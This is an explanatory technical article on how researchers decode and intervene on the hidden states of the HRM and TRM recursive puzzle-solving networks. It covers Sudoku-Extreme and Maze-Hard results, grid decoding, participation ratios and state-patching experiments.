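# What the intermediate states of recursive puzzle-solving models reveal about how they solve puzzles

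## What are these models, and what intermediate states do they have?

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) are small neural networks that solve hard Sudokus and mazes. Each repeatedly applies the same few layers to its hidden states, which are large arrays of numbers inside the network, and then converts one of them into a completed grid. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2025) introduced HRM, which has 27 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, October 2025) introduced TRM, which simplified the design to a single network of 5 to 7 million parameters and got better results.

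Large language models usually approach puzzles by writing out intermediate steps in words, which is called chain of thought. The intermediate steps of HRM and TRM exist only as successive values of their hidden states, so researchers have to study how these models solve a puzzle by reading those values or by changing them and observing the effect.

### The two puzzle sets

Wang and colleagues built Sudoku-Extreme because the puzzles in common Sudoku collections can be solved with elementary techniques. They combined about 1.15 million easier puzzles with 3.1 million that Sudoku enthusiasts regard as exceptionally difficult, and held back a tenth of the total for testing. They measured difficulty by counting how often tdoku, a fast conventional solver, has to guess and backtrack. It does so an average of 22 times per puzzle on Sudoku-Extreme, compared with 0.45 on Sudoku-Bench, a recent set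 of handmade puzzles.

The standard training set contains only 1,000 of these puzzles, so researchers make more by relabelling digits and shuffling rows and columns in ways that keep each puzzle valid. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) adds 1,000 altered copies of each original, for a total of 1,001,000 training grids. The test set has 422,786 puzzles. Every puzzle has exactly one solution, and the usual score, exact accuracy, counts a puzzle as solved only if all 81 cells are right.

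Maze-Hard consists of 30×30 mazes, 1,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, in which the network must mark a shortest route from start to goal. Wang and colleagues kept only mazes whose shortest route is longer than 110 steps. Scoring is less reliable than in Sudoku because comparing outputs with the answer key marks some correct routes as wrong. *Breaking Diffusion* (2026) points out that every test maze has several shortest routes, but the key contains only one. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) found TRM outputs that differed from the reference route but were still valid solutions.

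### Why a single pass does badly

An ordinary Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, passes its input once through a fixed stack of layers. Solving a hard Sudoku can require a long chain of deductions, each depending on earlier ones. Wang and colleagues argue from complexity theory that a fixed stack cannot carry out computations that need too many sequential steps. But that theory concerns problems of growing size, and a Sudoku grid always has 81 cells, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theory.

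In their comparison, an eight-layer Transformer of HRM's size, trained the same way on 1,000 examples, solved none of the test puzzles in either set. Too little data does not fully explain the failure on Sudoku, because the same network reached only 16.9% when trained on all 3.8 million training Sudokus. Making the network wider did not help, while making it deeper improved accuracy up to a level well short of perfect.

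Rodrigues and Kang ran a similar test and measured accuracy on individual cells as well as whole puzzles. Their one-pass Transformer filled about 61% of cells correctly but never solved more than 0.4% of 500 test puzzles. With roughly 31 wrong cells in each grid, the network learns a good deal about where digits go but fails to make them all fit together. For mazes, Wang and colleagues cite an earlier 175-million-parameter Transformer, trained on a million examples, whose accuracy stayed below 20% even with 64 attempts per maze.

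### How HRM computes an answer

HRM has four trainable parts: an input layer f_I, a low-level module f_L, a high-level module f_H and an output layer f_O. The two modules are four-layer Transformers with the same design but separate weights. Each module updates its own hidden state, z_L for the low level and z_H for the high level. Each state holds a vector of 512 numbers for every position in the grid.

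```
x̃    =  f_I(x)                 once: encode the puzzle x
z_L  ←  f_L(z_L, z_H, x̃)       T times, while z_H stays fixed
z_H  ←  f_H(z_H, z_L)          once, using the latest z_L
                               (repeat the last two lines N times)
ŷ    =  f_O(z_H)               read out the answer
```

First, the input layer turns the symbol in each cell into a vector. The low-level module then updates z_L several times, each time combining the previous z_L with the encoded puzzle and the current z_H, which stays fixed during these updates. The high-level module then updates z_H once, using the resulting z_L, and this completes one cycle. After N cycles, the output layer assigns a probability to every symbol in every cell, and the most likely symbol in each cell goes into the output grid.

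The clues enter only the low-level update, so they reach z_H through z_L. Because the answer comes only from z_H, anything the low-level module works out has to pass into z_H before it can affect the output.

One pass through all N cycles is a segment (other papers call it a "supervision step", "outer step" or "ACT step"). A run consists of up to 16 segments, each starting from the two states that the previous one ended with. This repetition is the outer loop. The first segment starts from vectors that the designers drew at random once and then fixed, so every puzzle starts from the same states and a run is deterministic.

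The released HRM uses N = T = 2, as Rodrigues and Kang confirm, so each segment has four low-level updates and two high-level ones. A run of 16 segments makes 96 module calls, 64 low-level and 32 high-level. Each call runs four layers, so there are 384 layers between the puzzle and the final answer, compared with eight in the one-pass Transformer of the same size.

### Training one segment at a time

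To train a network, software compares its output with the correct answer and calculates a gradient, which gives each parameter's contribution to the error and so the direction in which to adjust it. Tracing a gradient back through all 384 layers would mean storing every intermediate result. HRM avoids this through deep supervision. After each segment, the training program compares the decoded grid with the solution, adjusts the parameters, and passes z_H and z_L to the next segment as plain numbers, with no record of how they were computed. The papers call this last step "detaching" the states. Even within a segment, HRM traces the gradient only through the final update of each module. The justification for this shortcut assumes that the states have settled.

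Because the state is detached between segments, no gradient runs from one segment back into the one before it, so training never directly rewards a segment for planning ahead by leaving a state that is wrong now but useful later. Each segment has the same target, the complete solution. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) goes further and describes every segment as trained to solve the whole puzzle in one step. Since all segments share the same parameters, they could still learn to divide the work usefully over time, but this would be a by-product of training.

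The halting head is a small additional output that uses z_H at the end of a segment to estimate the value of stopping and the value of continuing. Stopping earns 1 if the grid is exactly right and 0 otherwise. The target for continuing is the larger of the two estimates one segment later. In training, a run ends once the estimate for stopping exceeds the estimate for continuing, except that the program sometimes imposes a longer minimum so that the network also trains on long runs.

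The halting head's main purpose is to save training time. On Sudoku-Extreme, the average training run lasts fewer than two segments, according to Jolicoeur-Martineau, so the models train mostly on the first few segments. At test time, HRM and TRM normally run all 16 segments regardless of the head's output. Researchers can still use that output as a running estimate of whether the current grid is correct.

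### What TRM changes

Jolicoeur-Martineau kept the outer loop and deep supervision but simplified nearly everything inside the segment. One two-layer network replaces the two four-layer modules and updates both the low-level and high-level states. The two updates differ in that the network receives the encoded puzzle only when it updates the low-level state.

TRM also uses new names for the states, with y corresponding to z_H and z to z_L. The names reflect a different interpretation, in which y is the current proposed answer in encoded form and z is scratch work, comparable to a chain of thought, that helps improve it. On this view, there is no hierarchy to explain. The network needs y to retain its answer and z to retain the reasoning that led to it.

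In the standard schedule, six updates of z and one of y form a recursion, and three recursions form a segment. That makes 21 network calls per segment and 336 in a run of 16 segments, or 672 layers in all. The first two recursions in each segment run without gradients. Training backpropagates through all seven network calls of the third, whereas HRM backpropagates through only the last two. This change had the largest effect of any in Jolicoeur-Martineau's tests. Reverting to HRM's method lowered TRM's accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 87.4% to 56.5%.

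The halting head is also simpler than HRM's. It estimates only the probability that the current grid is correct, and training on a puzzle stops when that probability exceeds 50%. HRM also estimated the value of continuing, which required an extra forward pass at every training step.

"TRM" refers to two networks, and later studies use both. One has self-attention, the Transformer component that lets each position draw on any other depending on their contents. The other replaces self-attention with a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that mixes positions in a fixed learned pattern. The MLP version solves 87.4% of Sudoku puzzles, compared with 74.7% for the self-attention version, but fails completely on the larger maze grids.

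### Where a state can be read

The schedules determine how many intermediate states there are to examine, and deep supervision determines which of them training has tied to an answer.

| What to read | Times per HRM run | Times per TRM run | Direct training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level state (z_L, or z) after each of its updates | 64 | 288 | None |
| High-level state (z_H, or y) after each of its updates | 32 | 48 | The solution, at the last update of each segment only |
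| Both states together at the end of a segment | 16 | 16 | The solution, for the high-level part |
| Halting head's output | 16 | 16 | Whether the grid is correct |

The high-level state at the end of a segment is the safest one to decode, because training fits the output layer to that state. The output layer can also be applied to earlier high-level states in the same segment, but training doesn't require them to decode well.

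The low-level state, z_L, is harder to interpret. To get a grid at every timestep, Wang and colleagues ran one extra high-level update on the current pair of states and decoded the result. Each grid shows what HRM would answer if it updated z_H at that timestep. Because the grid depends on both states and on the high-level module, it cannot by itself show what z_L contains.

Other studies track the numbers in the model's states rather than the grid. Krishna and colleagues join TRM's two states into one at the end of each segment and measure how far this joint state moves from one segment to the next. In their models, each state has 512 numbers at each of 97 positions, 81 of which are the Sudoku cells, so the joint state has about 99,000 numbers. Each segment passes only these two states to the next, so the puzzle and the joint state together determine the rest of the run.

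### How well the models do

HRM scored 55.0% on Sudoku-Extreme and 74.5% on Maze-Hard. Wang and colleagues also describe its Sudoku performance as nearly perfect, but this is true of the version they trained on all 3.8 million puzzles, not the version they trained on 1,000. TRM scored 87.4% on Sudoku-Extreme with its MLP version and 85.3% on Maze-Hard with its attention version.

By late 2026, recursive models could solve nearly every puzzle in Sudoku-Extreme. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone et al., 2026) reports 99.9% accuracy. Its network learns to give each hidden state a score, called its "energy", and each update moves the state towards lower energy. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (Salvatori, Forasassi et al., 2026) reports about 99% with 16,000 parameters, fewer than a thousandth of HRM's, by building into the network the links between cells in the same row, column or box.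 *Thinking with Looped Flows* (2026) reports 97.9% for a model that takes 128 steps and 74.5% for the same model with eight.

Such scores depend heavily on how much computation each method gets. The model card for *FPRM*, a variant that iterates until its state stops changing, lists 94.2% on Sudoku-Extreme with a limit of 35,000 iterations. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) retrained FPRM on TRM's 1,000 puzzles with their own training budget, and its best checkpoints averaged 71.1%.

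On Maze-Hard, part of the improvement came from correcting the training data. TRM's code enlarges the training set by rotating and mirroring each maze together with its reference route. The program that generated those routes used a fixed rule to choose among equally short ones. A mirrored route breaks that rule, so the network was learning from answers inconsistent with the test answers. When Glass and colleagues recomputed the route for every altered maze, TRM averaged 94.5% at its best checkpoints, nine points above the published score. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) reports 92.0% on the same test mazes for a newer fixed-point design.

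Ren and Liu, Rodrigues and Kang, and Krishna and colleagues all examined the internals of the 2025 designs, not these successors. The models they examined fail on a sizeable share of puzzles, so the researchers could compare failed runs with successful ones.

### Fixed points, basins and saddles

Much of the debate about HRM and TRM uses terms from dynamical systems, the branch of mathematics that studies the effects of applying the same rule repeatedly. Here the rule is a segment, which computes a new s from the old one, s ← F(s; x), where s is the two states together and x is the puzzle. The outer loop repeats F.

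The hidden state is like the position of a ball rolling over hilly ground, slowed by heavy drag. Each puzzle has its own landscape.

- A *fixed point* is a place where the ball stays put if one sets it down there exactly. In symbols, s* = F(s*; x).
- An *attractor* is the bottom of a hollow. A ball that starts nearby rolls in, and after a small push it rolls back. An attractor can also be a set of states, for instance a loop that the state goes round for ever.
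- The *basin* of an attractor is all the ground from which the ball ends up in that hollow.
- A *saddle point* is like a mountain pass. A ball coming down the ridge slows almost to a halt at the pass, since the ground rises in front of it and behind it, and then slips off into the valley on one side. From a distance it may look as if it had come to rest.

The state can stop changing even though the grid decoded from it is incorrect. Such a state is called a spurious fixed point.

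The hillside picture is misleading in one respect, because a ball always moves downhill but HRM and TRM have no built-in equivalent of height that every update must lower. Their states can therefore wander or circle. Chen and colleagues' energy is designed to act something like a height.

The state is also distinct from the grid decoded from it. Decoding takes only the most likely symbol in each cell, so the numbers in the state can keep changing while the grid stays the same. Krishna and colleagues stress that a correct solution does not show that the underlying state has settled.

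### What HRM's designers claimed

Wang and colleagues designed HRM's two levels to keep it from settling too early. An ordinary recurrent network, which feeds its state back into itself, tends to approach a fixed point quickly, so its updates shrink and further steps add almost nothing. In *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?*, Ge and Liao (2026) call this "death for a reasoning system".

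HRM's proposed remedy is "hierarchical convergence". While z_H stays fixed, z_L settles towards an equilibrium that depends on z_H. The high-level update then changes z_H, and z_L starts moving towards a new equilibrium. The network can therefore keep computing for N × T steps, whereas a plain recurrent network would stall after about T.

In Wang and colleagues' interpretation of this mechanism, the high-level module "directs the overall problem-solving strategy", while the low-level module carries out the search or refinement that each step requires. The modules' names and the paper's recurring comparison with slow and fast brain regions reflect the same interpretation.

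Their evidence for the mechanism is a plot of how much each state changes per step. The changes in z_H shrink steadily. The changes in z_L shrink within each cycle and jump when z_H updates, whereas the changes in an ordinary recurrent network's state soon fall close to zero. But Jolicoeur-Martineau noticed that the plot comes from a run with seven cycles of seven low-level updates each, while the model behind the published scores uses two cycles of two. Two updates give z_L little time to settle before z_H changes again.

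The plot is weaker evidence of how the two states divide the work. The fast state jumps whenever the slow one changes, which we would expect if the slow state planned and the fast state carried out the plan. But we would equally expect it if the slow state were a draft answer and the fast state were scratch work that starts afresh whenever the draft changes, which is how Jolicoeur-Martineau describes them. Wang and colleagues wrote that definitively identifying the algorithm HRM carries out was beyond the scope of their paper, but they made a start by decoding the states into grids at successive timesteps.

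## What appears when the intermediate states are turned back into grids?

In HRM and TRM, the output layer turns hidden states into grids. Applying it before the run has finished shows the answer so far. Researchers who study language models use the same technique, called the "logit lens", when they pass the state after each layer of a Transformer through the model's final output matrix. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), a study of an ordinary Transformer trained on Sudoku, calls the result the model's "current best guess".

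### From state to grid

The output layer works on one cell at a time, multiplying the 512 numbers at that cell's position by a learned matrix to score every symbol. It doesn't compare cells with one another, so a decoded Sudoku can easily have two 7s in the same row.

To get pictures from the middle of a cycle, Wang and colleagues put one extra step in front of the output layer:

```
z̄     =  f_H(z_H, z_L)            one extra high-level update
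p     =  f_O(z̄)                   a probability for each symbol in each cell
grid  =  likeliest symbol in each cell
```

The extra state z̄ is used only to make the picture. In the standard schedule, each high-level update follows two low-level ones. A picture made after the first low-level update therefore shows the result of applying the high-level update early, and a picture made just after z_H has changed shows the result of two high-level updates in a row. These grids are previews and can differ from the grid HRM outputs at the end of the segment.

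Other researchers skip the extra step and apply the output layer directly to z_H, or even to z_L.

### What HRM's designers saw

Wang and colleagues decoded HRM's states on three kinds of puzzle and described a different process for each. On a maze, HRM "appears to initially explore several potential paths simultaneously". It then drops blocked or inefficient routes, settles on an outline and refines it. On a Sudoku, the process "resembles a depth-first search approach", in which the model seems to try out solutions and backtrack from dead ends. On ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid, HRM makes small successive edits. Wang and colleagues compare this to hill climbing, a method that keeps making small improvements.

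Wang and colleagues worded these claims cautiously and called for further research, but they also concluded that HRM can adapt its approach to the task. Their evidence is a single figure that follows one puzzle of each kind. In the Sudoku row, grey shading marks cells that changed since the previous picture, and red marks cells that break a rule. They did not compare the sequence with the record of a real search.

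Depth-first search is a standard way for a program to solve a hard Sudoku. The program writes a digit into an empty cell, works out the consequences and continues until some cell has no possible digit left. It then erases everything back to its latest guess and tries the next digit. It has to keep track of where it guessed and which digits it has tried.

A sequence of decoded grids in which digits appear, conflict and are replaced could come from a backtracking search or from any process that starts with a faulty grid and keeps correcting it. To tell the two apart, it would help to check whether the grid returns to an earlier state after a conflict, and whether the next attempt differs from the one that failed.

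A depth-first solver spends most of its time with a partly filled grid, but HRM's output layer learns to put a digit in every cell because the solutions used in training have no blanks. Even if HRM's hidden state contained a partial grid and a list of untried options, the decoded grid would still show 81 digits. A full grid with clashes is therefore poor evidence that HRM works by repairing full grids.

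Krishna and colleagues' results allow TRM to be roughly compared with the Sudoku solver tdoku. They ran TRM on 1,000 hard Sudokus for up to 512 segments, recorded when it first solved each puzzle, and compared this with the number of times tdoku has to backtrack on the same puzzle. If TRM searched the way tdoku does, it should take longer on puzzles that need more backtracks. The attention version solved 875 puzzles, and it tended to solve those with more backtracks very slightly sooner (a rank correlation of −0.10). The correlation for the MLP version was nearly the same. This is fairly good evidence that TRM does not imitate tdoku's search. It is weaker evidence against search in general, because a program that filled the cells in a different order would reach different dead ends. The experiment did not test HRM.

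### Why every grid looks like an attempt

Deep supervision would make the decoded grids look like attempts at a solution whatever process produced them. Every segment has the full solution as its training target, so each learns to give what Rodrigues and Kang call "a usable prediction". Sixteen such grids in a row will look like 16 attempts, each usually somewhat better than the last. The training target alone would produce much the same sequence, so this sequence alone does not show that the model is trying, checking and correcting.

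Grids also fill in gradually in networks without HRM's fast and slow modules, so gradual filling is not evidence that one module is planning and directing another. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) decodes the successive states of a Universal Transformer, a network that applies the same layer repeatedly. In one example with 23 clues, the number of correct cells rises from 31 to 53, 60, 74 and finally all 81. In another example, the network gets only 43 cells right after 18 steps, and most of the errors are in regions that need long chains of deduction.

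The maze pictures can show two routes at once because the output layer decides each cell separately. If the network gives roughly equal probability to two routes, the cells along both may come out as "path". A search that follows several branches in parallel would produce the same picture, but so would a network whose output does not yet favor one of two good answers. This can happen on Maze-Hard because some of its mazes have more than one shortest route.

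### How much is there after one segment

Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, decoded the states of HRM and TRM into grids at the start of a run, after the first segment and at the end. On mazes, most of the final path is already visible after one segment. Sudoku grids have a recognisable structure by then but take several more segments to finish. The hidden states also change a great deal at first on mazes and then very little, while on Sudoku the changes shrink over several segments. On ARC-AGI, the size of the changes doesn't drop sharply. Miyanishi and Morimura used the pictures to choose which part of the run to study. They call the pictures observational, meaning that they cannot show which parts of a state influence later updates.

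Rodrigues and Kang decoded HRM's paths after each segment on 300 mazes. They counted a path as valid if it joined start and goal, crossed no wall and had no branches. Only 24.7% of the paths were valid after the first segment, but 88.7% were valid after the second, and the share stayed near 93% after later segments. The two studies are compatible, since a path can be mostly in place and still have a gap or an extra branch that makes it invalid.

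These figures limit how long HRM could explore several routes. A picture with two routes has a branch, so it counts as invalid. By the end of the second segment, at most about one maze in nine could still show two routes. If HRM does compare routes, it does so mainly in the first two of its 16 segments.

TRM is about as fast. In Krishna and colleagues' test on 1,000 mazes, 790 outputs matched the answer key after two segments, 800 after three, and 788 at the end of the run, so the last 13 segments brought no net gain.

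Sudoku takes longer, and how much longer depends on the puzzle. The MLP version of TRM solved 66 of 100 easy Sudokus in the first segment. Of the hard ones it solved within the usual 16 segments, half took three segments or fewer, and a quarter took six or more. These figures are for collections of puzzles, and a single puzzle can behave differently. Ren and Liu describe a critical step at which the answer suddenly becomes correct.

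### An answer and a scratch state

Jolicoeur-Martineau used a decoded Sudoku to argue for TRM's simpler account of the two states. The example shows the puzzle, its solution, and the grids decoded from z_H and z_L. The z_H grid is almost identical to the solution. The z_L grid repeats the same few digits within a row and does not preserve the clues.

Jolicoeur-Martineau concludes from this that z_H "is simply the current (embedded) solution", which the output layer can turn back into a grid. The other state, z_L, does not correspond to a solution, but the next high-level update can use it to produce one. On this account, a network without a separate answer state would have to store its answer in z_L, leaving less room there for intermediate work.

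Jolicoeur-Martineau tested this by changing the number of states. TRM normally has two and scores 87.4% on Sudoku-Extreme. A version that carried only one state from segment to segment scored 71.9%, and a version that split the scratch state into six, for seven states in all, scored 77.6%. Two states worked best in this design, which fits the account. But we can't tell from the scores what either state contains, and a second state might help for some other reason.

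The decoded example is also weaker evidence than it looks. Training fits the output layer only to z_H, so we should expect z_H to decode into a good grid. If z_L uses a different code, we should expect it to decode into nonsense even if it holds a complete copy of the answer. The example therefore shows that the two states encode things differently in that model at that moment, but not how much information z_L contains about the solution.

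Miyanishi and Morimura's pictures suggest that even the difference in encoding may not be general, since in one Sudoku z_L does decode into something like an answer. They decoded both TRM states after each of the three recursions in the puzzle's first segment. After the first recursion, neither grid makes sense, and z_L gives a 5 in nearly every cell. After the second, both grids contain many different digits. After the third, the two grids appear to agree in most cells, and both look close to a solution, with some digits still repeated.

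One possible reason is that TRM uses a single network to update both states, so it could easily learn to encode them similarly. The two examples may also come from differently trained copies of TRM, or from different points in a run. Each example shows only one puzzle, so it is hard to tell which is typical.

A fairer test of what z_L contains is to train a separate decoder for it. Rodrigues and Kang did this for HRM with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a given fact from a hidden state. They trained one set to identify the digit in each cell. Probes reading z_L were right 63.6% of the time after the first segment and 90.9% after the last, while probes reading z_H were right about 98.5% of the time from the beginning. Rodrigues and Kang class digit identity as information that a state takes from the puzzle itself, so clues may account for part of these scores. Even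 so, HRM's low-level state clearly holds a good deal of information about digits by the end of a run, though in a less accessible form than z_H.

At the end of a segment, z_H can safely be called the "current answer" because training makes that description true. It is reasonable to guess that z_L is a "scratch state", but decoding alone cannot confirm this. Experiments that remove or replace each state during a run test the guess more directly.

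### What the likeliest digit hides

A decoded grid shows only the most probable digit in each cell, not the probabilities. Suppose the model assigns a cell a 41% probability of being a 4 and 39% of being a 7, and the next segment reverses those figures. The 4 in the grid becomes a 7, which looks like a decision to backtrack, although the probabilities have hardly changed. A fall from 95% to 45% would be a much larger change, but the grid would not show it if that digit were still the most probable.

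Krishna and colleagues tested how much useful information this throws away. They used a trained attention version of TRM that solved 531 of 1,000 hard Sudokus in 16 segments. In the other 469, the final grid was full but broke the rules. They then replaced the usual decoding with a small search program. For each blank cell, the program kept only the k digits TRM rated most likely, then used backtracking to look for a combination that obeyed the rules and the clues.

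| Digits kept per blank cell (k) | Puzzles solved | Positions searched, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.1% | 59 |
| 2 | 53.3% | 59 |
| 3 | 53.7% | 659 |
| 4 | 75.4% | 9,304 |
| 9 | 100% | 16,049 |

With four digits per cell, the program solved 223 puzzles that the ordinary decoding had missed, a gain of 22.3 percentage points. In each of these puzzles, the right digit was among TRM's top four in every blank cell. The puzzles have 55 to 60 blanks, too many for this to happen by chance. The final state evidently contained information about the solution that the decoded grid left out.

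It is unclear how much TRM contributed to the extra solutions, because the search program is a complete Sudoku solver on its own. In the control in the table's last row, the program considers all nine digits, ignoring TRM's ratings, and solves every puzzle. Krishna and colleagues also chose k = 4 using the same 1,000 puzzles, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

Some of the information may also be elementary, since the clues in a cell's row, column and box already rule out several digits. A network that had learned only to give those digits low scores would often have the right one in its top four. It would have helped to compare the results with a solver that doesn't use TRM and simply keeps every digit the clues allow.

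Oddly, going from one digit to three gains only six puzzles, while adding the fourth gains 217. In each of those 217, TRM rated exactly three wrong digits above the correct one in at least one cell. It was not hesitating between two candidates there, as a person might. A picture of the likeliest digits does not show this.

### Mazes that only look wrong

Decoded mazes have the opposite problem, since a grid can count as wrong when the route in it is perfectly good. Krishna and colleagues checked all 212 TRM outputs that differed from the answer key at the end of the 1,000-maze test:

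| Final output | Mazes |
|---|---|
| Matches the answer key | 788 |
| Different route, equally short | 75 |
| Valid route, but longer | 116 |
| Not a valid route | 21 |

The task is to find a shortest route, so the 75 equally short ones are correct. Counting them would raise the score from 78.8% to 86.3%. The 116 longer routes fail the task, but they exceed the shortest length by only about two cells on average. TRM failed to connect start and goal properly in 2.1% of mazes. Rodrigues and Kang found that 92.4% of HRM's final paths on the test mazes were valid, compared with its published score of 74.5% for matching the answer key.

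This affects how to measure progress during a run. Progress is often measured by counting the cells that match the answer key, but most cells in a maze are walls or open floor that never change, so the count is high even for a useless route. Krishna and colleagues therefore also scored the overlap between the path cells alone, from 0 to 1. The 191 valid routes that differed from the key averaged 0.87, while the 21 invalid ones averaged 0.90. By that measure, a run that moved from an invalid route close to the key to a valid but different route would appear to get worse.

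## Do the high-level and low-level states do different jobs?

z_H holds the current answer, but decoding doesn't show whether it also directs the work of z_L, as HRM's designers proposed. Researchers have also looked for a division of labour by comparing statistics of the two states and by altering one state mid-run to see how this affects the answer.

### How many dimensions each state uses

Wang and colleagues offer two statistics as evidence of a hierarchy. One is how far each state moves per step, which cannot show whether z_H is a plan or a draft answer. Jolicoeur-Martineau adds that neither state really settles, even by this measure. The changes in z_H stay well above zero throughout, and z_L is still far from equilibrium when HRM's training method assumes it has reached one.

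The other statistic is the participation ratio, an estimate from neuroscience of how many dimensions a group of neurons uses. To calculate it for HRM, Wang and colleagues recorded each state over many Sudoku runs and computed the covariance matrix of the recordings. The eigenvalues of that matrix, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, give the variance along each of a set of independent directions.

```
PR  =  (λ₁ + λ₂ + ...)²  /  (λ₁² + λ₂² + ...)
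```

The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and k if it spreads equally over k directions. Three directions with variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 100/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variation lies along one of them.

| Participation ratio over 100 Sudokus | z_H | z_L |
|---|---|---|
| Trained HRM | 89.95 | 30.22 |
| Untrained HRM with random weights | 40.75 | 42.09 |

Wang and colleagues analysed the version of HRM trained on all 3.8 million puzzles. When they increased the number of puzzles in the analysis from 10 to 100, the participation ratio of z_H rose, while that of z_L stayed level. They compare this with the mouse cortex, where areas higher in the processing hierarchy also have higher participation ratios. The high-level ratio is about three times as high as the low-level ratio in HRM, and a little over twice as high in the mouse. They conclude that HRM has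 learned an organising principle of the brain, but stress that the evidence is correlational.

The untrained control shows that training, not the architecture, creates the gap. But deep supervision would create one whether or not z_H plans anything. The output layer must decode a different full grid from z_H for each puzzle, so z_H has to vary in many ways, and in more ways as the analysis includes more puzzles. Training sets no such target for z_L. A z_H that only stored the answer could therefore show the same pattern.

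The participation ratio also depends heavily on how one summarises the state. Using the released Sudoku model, Rodrigues and Kang averaged z_H over all grid positions before finding its main directions. Two directions accounted for 57% of the variation, which limits the participation ratio to at most about 6. Both analyses can be right, because averaging obscures whatever is specific to single cells. Together they suggest that much of the high figure for z_H may come from cell-by-cell content, which is what an encoded answer would consist of.

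### Altering HRM's states on Sudoku

Rodrigues and Kang tested the states more directly. They took the released HRM checkpoints for Sudoku and mazes, which are two separately trained copies of the network, and ran them for all 16 segments without retraining. During a run they altered one of the two states, and they compared the result with an undisturbed run on the same puzzle. They made four kinds of change:

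- *Zeroing* sets every number in a state to 0, either in one segment or in all of them.
- *Freezing* holds a state at its current value from a chosen segment onward.
- *Time-shifting* moves z_H from one segment of a run into another segment of the same run.
- *Donor patching* replaces a state with the corresponding state from a different puzzle.

The first three experiments used 1,000 Sudokus, on which undisturbed HRM fills 81.8% of cells correctly. Donor patching used 250 pairs of puzzles, with a starting accuracy of 78.3%. The table gives the change in cell accuracy in percentage points.

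| Change to the run | Applied to z_H | Applied to z_L |
|---|---|---|
| Zero in all segments | −19.3 | −19.3 |
| Zero in segment 13 only | −13.0 | −0.3 |
| Zero in segment 16 only | −26.0 | Less than 1 point lost |
| Freeze from segment 5 | −2.0 | +0.2 |
| Donor state in segment 5 | −60.6 | −2.3 |
| Donor state in segment 16 | −66.7 | −0.1 |

Donor patching, which replaces a state with one from another puzzle, gives the clearest result. Replacing z_H in the last segment lowers accuracy to 11.6%. Two unrelated Sudoku solutions agree in about one cell in nine, or 11.1%, so the output has almost no connection left to the original puzzle. Rodrigues and Kang found that the output moves towards the donor puzzle and overwrites some of the printed clues. This can happen because the clues reach z_H only through z_L. Replacing z_L does almost no harm, evidently because HRM can replace a wrong z_L with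 a usable one within a single segment.

As Rodrigues and Kang describe the procedure, HRM runs eleven more segments with the correct clues after receiving a donor z_H in segment 5, but its final grid is still mostly wrong. Zeroing z_H as late as segment 13 lowers the score by only 13 points. HRM recovers much better from a missing answer than from a complete answer to the wrong puzzle.

Zeroing z_H hurts performance more the later it happens, with the drop rising from 6.8 points in the first segment to 26.0 in the last. Rodrigues and Kang take this as a sign that z_H accumulates the solution over the run. That is probably part of the reason, but the model also has fifteen segments to rebuild z_H after an early zeroing and hardly any time after a late one. This difference alone would make the drop grow, even if z_H held as much at the start of the run as at the end. Running extra segments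 after a late zeroing would help separate the two effects.

The first row of the table is harder to explain, because zeroing either state throughout the run lowers accuracy to the same 62.5%, close to the one-pass Transformer's 61%. For z_H, oddly, this is a smaller loss than zeroing it in the last segment alone. One possible explanation is that z_L comes to hold more of the answer when z_H is blank from the beginning, whereas zeroing z_H only in the last segment leaves no time for this.

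Zeroing z_L once in a later segment barely lowers accuracy, but zeroing it every time lowers accuracy by 19.3 points. Freezing it at any of the segments Rodrigues and Kang tried also has almost no effect. HRM therefore needs a reasonable z_L, but an old one seems to work as well as a current one. Part of the 19.3-point drop may come from the zeros themselves rather than the loss of information, because the run normally starts from fixed random vectors and an all-zero state is unlike anything in the network's training.

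Freezing z_H from the second segment onward lowers performance by 9.1 points, and the drop is smaller when freezing starts at a later segment. This is limited evidence about z_H's role, because freezing z_H also freezes the answer. The drop therefore mainly measures how much of the answer the model had yet to work out.

Time-shifting is more useful, because it moves z_H without the z_L from the same segment. Putting a later z_H, from segments 10 to 16, into segment 3 raises accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points. Putting an earlier z_H, from segment 11, into segments 14 to 16 lowers it by 0.2 to 0.6 points. These effects are small but in the expected directions, and they suggest that z_H holds the progress made on a Sudoku.

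On Sudoku, the two states do different jobs. HRM keeps its answer in z_H and can easily replace z_L. Rodrigues and Kang call z_H a "solution state" in their text and a "dynamic plan" in one caption, but their results support only the first description. Every experiment altered all of z_H at once, including the answer, so none could detect a plan that exists alongside the answer.

### Why mazes look different

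On mazes, Rodrigues and Kang measured the share of outputs that contain a valid path. Cell accuracy is almost useless here, since it changed by less than one point even when they zeroed a state in every segment. Without any intervention, HRM produced valid paths for 93.5% of the 200 mazes they used for zeroing and 92.0% of the 250 pairs they used for donor patching.

| Change to the run | Applied to z_H | Applied to z_L |
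|---|---|---|
| Zero in all segments | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Zero in segment 13 only | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Zero in segment 16 only | −38.5 | At most 4.5 points lost |
| Donor state in segment 5 | −0.8 | −43.2 |
| Donor state in segment 16 | −26 | 43 to 56 points lost |

Freezing either state had little effect. Time-shifting z_H forwards or backwards also had little effect, changing the share of valid paths by less than a percentage point. HRM has finished most of its route by the second segment, so these changes have little later progress to disturb.

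The two remaining experiments seem to disagree because they test different things. Zeroing does more damage when applied to z_H, while donor patching does far more damage when applied to z_L until the end of the run. Zeroing tests whether HRM can work without the contents of a state. If the other state and the maze supply enough to rebuild those contents, the loss will be small, however much the state contained. Donor patching supplies plausible but false contents, so it tests whether later updates use what a state contains. z_L can therefore be unnecessary and still strongly influence the path.

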